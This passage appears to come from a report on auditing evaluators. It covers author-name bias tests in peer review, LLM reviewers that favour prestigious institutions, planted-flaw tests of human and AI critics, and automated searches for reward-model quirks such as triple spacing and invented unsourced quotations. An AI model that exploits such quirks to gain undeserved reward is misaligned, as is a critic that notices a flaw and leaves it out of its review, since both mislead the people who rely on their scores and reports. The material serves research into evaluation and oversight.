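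False alarms can also have causes other than noise. In another simulation, the test had every paper's exact quality but still produced false alarms, because its formula used quality itself while reviewers responded to the cube of quality. Treating all of one reviewer's decisions as independent can also produce false alarms. Bidding can too, if lenient reviewers seek out papers by famous authors, because they can only do that when they see the names.

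None of this refutes the WSDM findings, and Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim it does. By a rough calculation that ignores the other author features, noise alone could explain the whole company effect only if papers from those companies averaged about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the rest in the blind scores. The conference's own data could show whether the gap was anywhere near that large.

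Their alternative, the disagreement test, needs no measure of quality. For each paper, the auditor takes one reviewer who saw the names and one who didn't, uses each reviewer only once, and keeps the pairs in which one voted to accept and the other to reject. If names have no effect, each reviewer in a pair is equally likely to have voted to accept.

Suppose there are 40 such disagreements over company papers, and the reviewer who saw the names accepted the paper in 28 of them, or 70%. For other papers, the figure is 48 out of 100. The auditor shuffles the labels "company" and "other" among the 140 disagreements many times and counts how often a gap of 22 points or more appears by chance. With these numbers, it would appear in about one shuffle in forty, which is reasonable evidence of bias.

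Seeing names might also make reviewers stricter with everyone. The disagreement test allows for this if the extra strictness multiplies every paper's odds of acceptance by the same factor. If it instead lowers every paper's chance by the same number of percentage points, the auditor needs a different test, which compares acceptance rates across all the pairs. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that no test is reliable under both assumptions, so the auditor has to decide which is more realistic. The choice matters less when the two halves gave similar scores overall, as they did at WSDM.

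They also recommend a different experiment. All reviewers bid without seeing names, the organisers match two reviewers to each paper, and a coin toss then decides which of the two will see the names. Any oddity in the matching therefore affects both conditions equally. However, this design reduces the sample size. WSDM had 121 reviewers in each half, so using each reviewer once would have left at most 121 pairs, and only some of those would have disagreed.

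### Comparing reviews before and after a change of policy

Few conferences run experiments on their reviewers, but many have changed their reviewing rules. ICLR began hiding authors' names in 2018. Manzoor and Shah (2020), in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, used that change to look for bias in what reviewers wrote. They divided papers by whether at least one author was at an institution in the United States or Canada.

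If reviewers write differently about the two groups, a classifier should be able to tell from a review which group the paper belongs to. But it might succeed only because the groups work on different topics. Manzoor and Shah therefore trained a second classifier to guess the group from the paper's abstract, and divided one performance by the other:

Δ = AUC of the review classifier / AUC of the abstract classifier

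bias = Δ in the year with names hidden − Δ in the year with names visible

AUC, the measure used in the bail study, is 0.5 for guessing. Suppose the review classifier reaches 0.70 and the abstract classifier 0.65 in the year with visible names, so Δ is 1.08. The next year, with names hidden, they reach 0.60 and 0.66, so Δ is 0.91. The estimated bias is −0.17, and the minus sign means reviews of the two groups became harder to tell apart once names were hidden. The classifiers used only counts of words and word pairs, and Manzoor and Shah sampled the later year's data to match the earlier year's size and mix of groups.

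The method assumes that Δ would have stayed the same if names had remained visible. A new set of harsher reviewers wouldn't violate this assumption if they were equally harsh to both groups, but a change that affected only one group would. To check the assumption, Manzoor and Shah repeated the calculation for pairs of years between which the visibility of names hadn't changed. They also calculated the change in the gap between the two groups' average ratings.

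| Years | Names | Change in Δ (text) | Change in the rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2018 | Visible, then hidden | −0.166 (p = 0.002) | −0.369 (p = 0.024) |
| 2018 to 2019 | Hidden in both | −0.070 (p = 0.308) | +0.138 (p = 0.219) |
| 2019 to 2020 | Hidden in both | +0.012 (p = 0.781) | +0.118 (p = 0.236) |

Both measures changed significantly only when ICLR hid authors' names. The text measure can't distinguish unusually harsh reviews from unusually kind ones, but the ratings can. Papers with an author in the United States or Canada scored an average of 0.665 points higher in 2017 and 0.297 points higher in 2018.

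Manzoor and Shah treat the ratings as the "ground truth" for checking the text method. The match suggests that the text method picks up the same change as the ratings. It is weaker evidence that bias caused the change, because the ratings analysis relies on a similar assumption. If papers from one group had become better or worse in 2018, both measures could have moved. The researchers considered this, and note that the gap shrank because the North American papers' ratings fell, at a time when research funding in both countries was rising. Dividing by the abstract classifier also corrects only roughly for topic. If the groups' abstracts became easier to tell apart but their reviews did not, Δ would fall even if reviewers behaved no differently.

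The same analysis found no significant effect of authors' perceived gender in either text or ratings. Manzoor and Shah stress that this doesn't establish that there was no effect, and they had gender data for only one pair of years.

The lead of 0.297 points that remained in 2018 may have come from better papers, more popular topics, or reviewers knowing who the authors were anyway, since ICLR lets authors post their papers online during review. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of which borderline papers conference chairs accept, directly tests for leaks of authors' identities, because chairs can't favour a prestigious institution they can't identify.

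Hiding names can also make reviewers look less reliable. According to *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022), which summarises another analysis of ICLR's change of policy, reviewers of the same paper disagreed more once they no longer saw who had written it. That may be a sign of improvement, because reviewers who all add a point for a famous author will agree more closely than they would without that shared cue.

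### Keeping the paper and changing its author

Another approach is to have reviewers judge the same paper under different conditions. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which Okike and colleagues submitted a made-up study to an orthopaedics journal under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 reviewers who judged it, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. Such tests require every reviewer to spend hours on a fake paper. An AI reviewer can read a real paper hundreds of times, with a different author name each time and no memory of previous readings.

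*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models as reviewers of 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The study credited each paper to invented authors at eight highly ranked universities, such as MIT, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. It recorded a hard rating, which is the whole number the model writes in its review, and a soft rating, which is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If a model gives a 60% probability to a 6 and 40% to a 7, the hard rating is 6 and the soft rating is 6.4. A more prestigious university might shift those probabilities to 55% and 45%, which would raise the soft rating to 6.45 but leave the hard rating at 6.

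The table shows how often each kind of university earned the same paper a higher rating, for papers that ICLR had accepted.

| Model and rating | Highly ranked wins | Lower-ranked wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, hard | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Ministral 8B, soft | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, hard | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, hard | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |

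All nine models favoured highly ranked universities. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the soft ratings as evidence of a hidden bias that safety training masks but doesn't remove. However, a win counts the same whether the margin is a full point or a hundredth of one. Ministral's 68.6% therefore shows that it favoured prestigious universities consistently, but not by how much. This preference seldom changed the rating an editor would see.

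Changes in decisions are a better measure of the effect's size. The team set an acceptance threshold using ratings of the papers with no author details, then added an author. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite moved 16.7% of rejected papers above the threshold when the author was from a highly ranked university, and 10.3% when the university was lower-ranked. The difference between universities matters more than either figure alone, because adding any author changed some decisions. QwQ 32B, for example, moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the threshold for a highly ranked university and 17.5% for a lower-ranked one.

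Other signs of status also affected ratings. Every model rated an author with 100 publications at leading venues above one with none in at least a fifth of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Nearly all the models rated senior researchers above undergraduates more often than the reverse. Gender had smaller effects, which differed between models. Some reviews mentioned affiliation openly, including one in which the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" and another in which authors from Carnegie Mellon were "a good sign".

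The AI system is itself the evaluator here, so the results describe h(x), not m(x). The researchers matched names to countries, so moving a paper from MIT to Gondar also replaced an American name with an Ethiopian one. The effect could therefore come from the name or the country rather than the university. Comparing MIT with Savannah State University would be a cleaner test, since both are in the United States and share the same two invented authors. Developers have since released much stronger models than these nine, so the size of the effect may differ today.

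### When the suspect feature is part of the paper

A conference can hide a paper's authors but not its subject. In research on language technology, many reviewers treat English as the default, and a study of another language may strike them as narrow. An auditor can't isolate this bias by changing the language studied from Korean to English, because the data, methods and results would change too.

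*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' comments with what each paper set out to do. Asking for tests on more languages is fair if the authors say their method works for any language, but biased if they claim only to study Korean. Praise can also be biased, when a reviewer welcomes work on a neglected language without discussing the methods or results. At least three specialists with access to the full paper labelled each of 529 comments, and they found 73 cases of negative bias and 17 of positive bias. The most common kind of negative bias, at 62%, was a demand that results apply to languages the authors had made no claims about. Other reviewers dismissed the work's impact, questioned the choice of language or treated English as the required benchmark.

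The team then had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, look for such comments in 15,645 reviews. It flagged 14.8% of the reviews of papers on a single language other than English and 0.4% of those on English papers. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a reviewer can hardly complain that an English paper has no English data. But a reviewer can ask for more languages in any paper. By the team's figures, that complaint appeared in about 6.7% of reviews of the non-English papers and 0.3% of reviews of the English ones, a twentyfold difference.

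Whether such comments are a fault depends on the intended standard, since a conference could decide to reward breadth. The written reviewing guidelines for these conferences, however, warn against dismissing work because its authors tested it only on a language other than English.

The exact rates are less certain. Gemini had only the title, abstract and review, so it may have flagged fair requests that responded to broad claims in the body of the paper. But most of the public reviews are of accepted papers, so if biased reviews lead to rejection, the true rate is higher. The study also counts comments without measuring how much they lower scores. A reviewer might ask for English data and still recommend acceptance. Comparing the scores of flagged and unflagged reviews would bring back the original problem, because the papers may differ in quality.

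### Which design fits which data

| What the auditor has | What to do | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and their scores | Predict the scores from surface features, and treat the strongest ones as leads to test | Surface features may go with real quality |
| Reviews from before and after a conference hid names | Compare the gap between groups in both periods, and repeat for years with no change | Anything else that changed for only one group |
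| Reviewers willing to take part in an experiment | Match two to each paper, hide the names from one at random, and compare their disagreements | Small samples, and authors whom reviewers recognise anyway |
| An AI reviewer | Submit the same paper with different author details | Swaps that change several details at once |
| A feature that nobody can hide or swap | Judge the comments against the paper's stated aims and a written standard | Disputed readings of the standard, and an unknown effect on scores |

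## Finding the flaws that evaluators miss

Unlike a quirk or a prejudice, a blind spot doesn't show up in the feedback, because it doesn't change any item's score. If raters never notice that a summary reverses a study's conclusion, summaries with and without that mistake get the same scores, and a model that predicts the scores perfectly will score them the same too. A search for recurring features won't find the mistake either, because it only finds features that affect the verdicts, so the auditor has to supply items with known flaws.

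### Planting flaws

The usual way to get such items is to damage good ones.

1. The auditor lists types of flaw that matter by the intended standard, such as a figure that contradicts a table.
2. The auditor plants one flaw at a time in otherwise sound items, and makes harmless edits of similar size to other copies.
3. The evaluators score and criticise the versions, with different people reading each one. An evaluator model can first predict the results for thousands of pairs, to show which types deserve people's time.
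4. For each type, the auditor works out how often critiques mention the flaw and how far the score falls.

Here are some invented results for 100 papers per row, scored out of ten.

| Edit to the paper | Critiques raising the problem, original | Critiques raising the problem, edited | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure in the text contradicts the table | 2% | 60% | −1.5 |
| The discussion of limitations disappears | 5% | 55% | −0.1 |
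| A correlation becomes a cause | 3% | 4% | −0.1 |
| American spelling becomes British | – | – | −0.1 |

Reviewers notice the contradictory figure and mark the paper down. More than half complain about the missing limitations, but the score falls no more than it does after a spelling change. The false causal claim affects neither the critiques nor the score. A reward model trained only on scores would not penalize either of the last two flaws, but they need different remedies. Reviewers need a rule for how much to deduct for missing limitations, and they need to learn to look for unsupported causal claims.

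When an evaluator seems to miss a flaw entirely, the number of critiques checked matters. If none of ten critiques mentions the flaw, the evaluator's true rate of mentioning it could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 3% if none of a hundred critiques mentions it.

The evaluator also has to be able to see the evidence of each flaw. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used contradictory numbers, reversed conclusions and descriptions that didn't match their figures. Some of these errors were detectable only from the figures, so a reviewer that reads only text could not find them.

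### Factual errors in chatbots' answers

An early study of language models, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), used errors that occurred naturally. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked each text for ten types of error. The researchers then predicted the ratings from the errors using Lasso regression, which fits a weighted sum and sets the least useful weights to zero.

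Six of the ten types of flaw kept a nonzero weight in the regression. Refusing a reasonable request counted against a text the most. Factual errors and misreporting of material in the request counted much less. The four types with no weight each occurred in less than 1% of texts, so the regression provides little evidence about them.

A low weight for factual errors could mean that raters noticed the errors and didn't mind, or that they didn't notice them. The regression can't separate the two, and the people who marked the errors may also have missed some. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked a sample of new answers themselves. They had instructed the models to write some answers cautiously and others assertively, and hadn't told the crowdworkers about these instructions.

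| Style requested | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors in cautious answers more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers only about a tenth as often, even though their instructions told them to look facts up. As a result, assertive answers seemed to the crowdworkers to contain fewer errors than cautious ones, when they actually contained more. The exact rates are uncertain, since the researchers checked only about 60 answers per style and were testing their own hypothesis. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

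The crowdworkers' error marks also partly reflected their overall impression. They marked more factual errors in an answer when it belonged to a different prompt, although a mismatch with the prompt doesn't make a statement false. Asking about errors first may help a little, since overall scores followed the marked errors more closely when the same people had just checked for errors.

Later evidence also suggests that raters give too little weight to accuracy. In the Chatbot Arena data, factual correctness was only slightly more strongly linked to winning than confidence was. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used a language model to criticise ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". People then reviewed the answers in which the model reported a problem, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered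 the answer's rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Overlooked errors don't account for the whole difference, because the critic had picked out suspicious answers and its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

A randomised trial published in 1998 tested medical journal reviewers this way. Researchers introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. They divided 420 reviewers into five groups to find out whether hiding the authors' names or requiring signed reports would improve the reviews. Neither change led reviewers to detect more of the weaknesses.

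In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested training instead, with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, the researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. On average, reviewers found only about three of the nine major errors. Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

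An average of three out of nine doesn't show whether the reviewers had blind spots. Perhaps each reviewer had a one-in-three chance of finding each error. Three independent reviewers would then miss a given error about 30% of the time (2/3 cubed), and more reviewers would reduce that. Or perhaps everyone found the same three errors and nobody found the other six, in which case more reviewers wouldn't help. The auditor needs the detection rate for each error to tell these cases apart.

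*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a similar test of AI reviewers, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so each model's misses seem to be consistent rather than random. Combining models helped because they missed different errors.

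All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, along with the details of their pre-registration (a public plan made before a study begins). A careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had left out any measures. Deletions may be hard to notice because nothing that remains on the page is wrong. The seven cases don't show that the systems tend to miss any particular kind of omission, though, because the test had fewer than two errors for each of its 62 categories. The count of seven also depends on an AI judge's decisions about which comments matched which errors, and Litvak checked only some of those decisions.

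In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to break the logic of 133 published papers. For example, one paper's claim to beat earlier speech models and text-only systems became a claim to beat all existing models. They compared 12 AI reviewers' reviews of 391 flawed versions with their reviews of 540 versions that had only harmless changes, such as different spelling or layout. For all 12 reviewers, the flaws had no significantly greater effect than the harmless changes on the score, the share of positive comments or the number of comments about soundness.

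To check that the test could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych simulated one that always pointed out the flaw and lowered its score. The test detected it easily, but a reviewer that notices one flaw in five would be much harder to detect. Reviews of the same paper before and after harmless edits shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the reviewer, and that much variation could hide small effects. Human annotators judged that about 10% of the planted flaws didn't make the paper unsound, and they often disagreed about which ones.

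Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, gave 115 of these flawed papers to other AI reviewers and checked whether the weaknesses listed in each review included the planted error. The best reviewer that relied on prompting alone mentioned 21% of the errors. So AI reviewers can notice such flaws, but perhaps too rarely to change the averages.

An AI reviewer's instructions affect which flaws it finds. *FLAWS* (2025) describes earlier work by Liu and Shah in which language models found few flaws when asked for a general review, but did better when asked to look for errors. An auditor should test the reviewer with the instructions it will have in actual use, then repeat the test with a direct request for errors. If the reviewer finds a flaw only in the second test, better instructions may be enough for it to catch it.

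### Flaws that came to light later

Planted flaws may differ from the mistakes people really make. Software projects provide real ones, because bugs that reviewers miss often surface later. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs from 98 public software projects and traced each to the change that introduced it. They then had AI agents review each change without telling them it contained a bug.

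The best agent's top five comments included 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed at the time, compared with 79.6% of those they had caught. Using the reviewers' comments as the answer key would have penalized agents for finding bugs the reviewers had missed.

The collection of natural flaws includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't reveal a kind of bug that nobody reports. Yang and colleagues also had to work out which change caused each bug, partly from who had last edited the faulty lines. When they checked 40 bugs from the whole collection, 37 were real bugs that a reviewer could have detected.

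### Models that write critiques

A model trained to imitate an evaluator's critiques can give the auditor hints about what the evaluator leaves out. A model trained to write better critiques than the evaluator may identify flaws that the evaluator never mentions, which gives the auditor possible blind spots to check. Treating this improved critic as a stand-in for the evaluator would hide those blind spots.

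Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to imitate critiques that paid labelers at OpenAI had written of short summaries. In a test, some labelers wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other labelers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight of the model's critiques.

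A model can help the same people it learned from, probably because many of their misses were lapses that not everyone in the group would have made. The labelers had instructions to read only as much of the source text as they needed, so some may not have reached the relevant passage. A model trained on everyone's critiques can raise a point that one labeler overlooked.

If nobody in the group ever mentions a flaw, the model has no example of a critique that raises it, although it may have learned about such flaws from its earlier training on general text. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognising that an answer was flawed than at naming the flaw, with no clear trend of larger models closing that gap. An auditor should therefore ask such a model for a score as well as a critique, because the score may reflect a flaw that the critique leaves out.

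More recent results on peer review are consistent with models inheriting omissions from the examples they imitate. Fang and colleagues compared four AI reviewers built on the same small language model. The two trained only to imitate examples mentioned 2% and 5% of the planted errors, while the two that were also trained with reinforcement learning mentioned 17% and 27%. The rewards depended partly on how closely the model's score matched the human reviewers' average, and partly on an AI judge's rating of how deeply the review engaged with the paper. They didn't depend on finding planted errors.

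The comparison doesn't show that imitation caused the omissions. The results don't include the same small model without any training, and reinforcement learning also improved basic competence, raising the share of valid reviews from 29% to 99% for the system that reached 27%. In Dycke and Gurevych's ranking of 12 AI reviewers by how strongly they reacted to flawed logic, the two trained on peer reviews came first and ninth. To test this directly, an auditor could record which planted flaws a group of evaluators misses, train a model on that group's critiques, and see whether the model misses the same ones.

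A critic can also find a flaw but leave it out of its review. ProReviewer, the system that reached 27% in Fang and colleagues' study, keeps notes as it reads, and some errors appeared in its notes but not in the final review. Reading such notes would help an auditor tell whether a critic missed a flaw or found it and didn't report it.

### Training a critic to find more

Planted flaws can also provide training data. To train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The programmers also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

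The programmers could rank critiques more easily when they knew where the bug was, because they could see which critiques had found it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even on naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that people ranked critiques less consistently when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. For natural bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also raised more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that didn't exist. Its critiques had fewer false alarms after people edited them, and these edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone. In an experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, however, AI reviews increased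 the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones.

### Counting false alarms

A critic that complains about everything will mention every planted flaw, so the auditor has to test it on sound items too. Otherwise, the critic's false alarms will look like flaws the evaluator missed. Litvak's test didn't do this. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors, but nobody knows how many of its other comments were right, because the original papers already had problems.

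Training can make false alarms more or less common. *PreciseCoder* (2026) gave models correct programs and measured how often the models left them unchanged. A small model did so 30.6% of the time. Training that rewarded it only for passing automatic tests lowered the figure to 19.3%. Training with a different reward raised it to 48.0%, although the training data contained no correct programs.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to run a critic several times and keep only the flaws it reports repeatedly. *PROBE* (2026) found that this makes AI bug-finders more precise but causes them to miss more bugs. Repeated findings were also more likely to match bugs that people had fixed, so in an audit of blind spots, the filter may throw out the flaws that people overlook. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) instead looks for a model's limits by counting a flaw as found if the model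 reports it in any of several readings. It also gives the false-alarm rate.

Someone has to decide which of a critic's complaints are true, and the design of that task affects how carefully people check. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged. An auditor who asks for a written correction with every objection may therefore get fewer objections and miss some valid ones. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference.

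## Searching for features that earn undeserved reward

An auditor can look for quirks by editing answers and seeing how the reward changes. The simplest approach is to test a list of suspected biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) checks five reward models for biases named in advance, such as length and overconfidence, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for length and vagueness with a thousand counterfactual pairs each. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) instead uses an open-ended search, in which language models propose features, test them and refine the promising ones. It found that one of the leading reward models gives extra reward to answers with three spaces between words, a feature that a list written in advance would be unlikely to include.

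### Two measures of a quirk

The search needs two numbers for each feature A. Both come from counterfactual pairs, in which one answer has A and the other doesn't. Bias strength, R(A), is the average difference in reward:

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) is the share of pairs in which a trusted judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half. Wang and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. A feature counts as a quirk if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5.

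Suppose an auditor suspects that a reward model favours answers that begin by praising the user's question. Here are invented results for four prompts.

| Prompt | Reward without praise | Reward with praise | Difference | Judge prefers | Counts towards J(A) as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | +1.1 | Without | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | +1.4 | Without | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | Tie | 0.5 |
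| 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | +1.7 | With | 1 |

R(A) = 4.0/4 = +1.0, and J(A) = 1.5/4 = 0.375. Praise therefore meets both conditions, though four prompts are far too few to rule out luck.

The condition on J(A) excludes some features that most people would call quirks. In the real study, ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised its reward by about 0.9 points, though the judge had no preference either way (0.50). The phrase adds nothing to the answer, but it fails the test because the condition requires the judge to prefer answers without it.

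### The search step by step

1. The auditor picks a topic and collects prompts on it. Wang and colleagues chose 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had language models write the prompts.
2. Several language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. Another language model reads scored answers to the same prompt and proposes features that are more common among the high scorers. After merging duplicates, the team kept 64 candidates per topic.
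4. A rewriting model adds each candidate feature to existing answers. The reward model and the judge compare the versions, which gives R(A) and J(A).
5. The auditor drops the weakest candidates on each measure and keeps the 16 with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A).
6. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the process returns to step 4. The fifth round of testing leaves ten candidates.
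7. The auditor tests these on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies, then removes duplicates and anything that people wouldn't mind.

In step 3, the team reversed the scores before showing them to the language model, so that it would look for features of bad answers. They also did not tell it that the task was about reward models, because it might then have listed well-known biases.

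Step 5 keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures, so an idea can survive even if it scores badly on one of them at first. The triple-space quirk began with a typo in a sampled answer, which led to a candidate about spelling errors. Typos lowered the reward (R = −0.40), but the judge almost always objected to them (J = 0.06). Later rounds changed typos to repeated words (R = −0.76, J = 0.00), then extra spacing (R = +0.91, J = 0.22), then triple spaces (R = +0.41, J = 0.03). A search that kept only the candidates with the highest rewards might have dropped the spelling-error candidate in the first round.

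### Results on a leading reward model

Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On prompts not used in the search, 10 of the 17 passed strict tests on both measures. The table shows six of the candidates, with a separate R(A) for each rewriting model.

| Topic | Feature | R(A), GPT-5 mini | R(A), Claude Haiku 4.5 | R(A), Grok 4.1 Fast | J(A) | Confirmed |
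|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official, with no source | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | 0.08–0.18 | Yes |
| AI consciousness | A claim to learn continuously from conversations | +0.84 | +0.95 | +0.57 | 0.11–0.12 | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 | 0.11–0.55 | Yes |
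| Python debugging | "Hope this helps!" at the end | +0.96 | +0.93 | +0.88 | 0.50 | No |
| TikTok ideas | Long bullet points | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 | 0.18–0.33 | No |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gain of 1.2 points gives a triple-spaced answer a 77% chance of beating the same answer with normal spacing, but the judge preferred the normal version about 98% of the time.

The effect of triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. They added 2.37 points to the reward for answers about conspiracy theories but subtracted 3.68 points for workplace emails. The effect was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven, and averaged about +0.07 over all 20, so a search that mixed the topics together would probably have missed it. The effect of formatting also varied with the type of request, though less strongly. Of seven formatting features, only bold text raised the reward on a broad mixture of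 prompts, but lists also raised it when users asked for a how-to guide. An auditor therefore has to search topic by topic, and may still miss a quirk that appears only on a topic left out of the search.

The search found unsourced quotations, a special case of a broader quirk. After reading the results, Wang and colleagues wrote the more general feature themselves, describing it as specific, plausible but false details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs.

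### Checking what the search can miss

To estimate how many quirks the search overlooks, the team planted three that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They used the same reward model as both the reward model and the judge, adding a bonus for the planted feature in the first role and subtracting the same amount in the second. They also added random noise to both scores. They then tested whether the language model in step 3 would propose the planted feature.

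The search often found the rewarded feature, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This suggests that the language model proposes conspicuous features whether or not they go with high scores. The success rate depended more on how common the feature was, and was highest when many answers had it and many didn't. Each estimate came from only ten trials, and the test didn't cover the later rounds, which can introduce features that the first answers lacked. For example, none of the sampled answers on political opinions had triple spaces.

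The team also compared the five-round search with a three-round search and a flat one that tested all its candidates at once. Each tested 320 candidates per topic. The team scored each search by adding up the bias strengths of the quirks it found, giving less credit to a quirk that resembled a stronger one. The five-round search generally did best and the flat search worst. These results are only suggestive, because the team ran each version once and only six topics produced any results.

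### When an edit changes more than one feature

R(A) measures the effect of a feature only if the rewriting model changes nothing else. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. A review's first letter shouldn't affect its reward, but one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the edit, which makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by two points.

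Their remedy is to rewrite the rewritten review and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o changed the same review back to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the difference was zero, which is correct. As the team planted more typos across the whole set of reviews, this estimate stayed near zero, while the estimate from single rewrites got steadily worse. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

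The method assumes that an edit has the same side effects in both directions, and that their influence on the reward doesn't depend on the feature. These assumptions are plausible for typos. But the method can't separate the effect of an invented quotation from the effect of the extra length, because adding the quotation always makes the answer longer and removing it always makes the answer shorter.

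Wang and colleagues mostly compared a single rewrite with the original answer, which saved money. They told the rewriting models to leave existing mistakes alone. GPT-5 mini then graded a sample of the pairs, including some with its own rewrites, and gave more than 95% of them 9 or 10 out of 10 for making minimal changes. But long bullet points appeared to add 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting and 0.27 when Claude Haiku did.

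The choice of rewriting model may also have influenced which features survived. The search used only GPT-5 mini until step 7, and GPT-5 mini's edits produced the largest reward gain for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The search may have favoured features that gain more reward because of how GPT-5 mini writes, or GPT-5 mini may make stronger edits in general.

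The team confirmed a quirk only if the effect appeared with at least two of the three rewriting models, but they applied this rule to R(A) and J(A) separately. For encouragement to gather evidence, the reward rose with edits by GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku, while the judge objected to edits by GPT-5 mini and Grok. Only GPT-5 mini's edits showed both effects. The same was true of one other confirmed feature, a list of mistakes that get wrongdoers caught.

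In replies about conspiracy theories, adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional raised the reward by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Some of the original replies were one-line refusals, such as "I can't help with that," so part of the gain may have come from adding any text at all. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this.

### Chance findings and the choice of judge

Some features will pass by chance, because the search can test 6,400 of them (320 candidates on each of 20 topics). Even if none had any effect, about 16 would pass a 5% test on both measures (0.05 × 0.05 × 6,400), assuming chance results on the two measures are independent.

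Retesting the survivors on new prompts removes most of these. Wang and colleagues also made the final test stricter to allow for the number of candidates. For each measure, they took the median of the three rewriting models' p-values, doubled it, and multiplied the result by 17. P-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.4 would give 0.0068, which is under their threshold of 0.01. Of the seven candidates that failed, three lacked only a clear objection from the judge, two lacked only a reliable gain in reward, and two lacked both.

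The judge is harder to correct for, because it determines which rewards count as undeserved. If the judge shares a quirk with the reward model, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the search will discard the feature. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds differences between two models, whichever of them is better. For example, the suggestion to see a mental health professional counts as a quirk because Claude preferred it in only 17% to 26% of pairs, but a developer might want a chatbot to say this to a distressed user.

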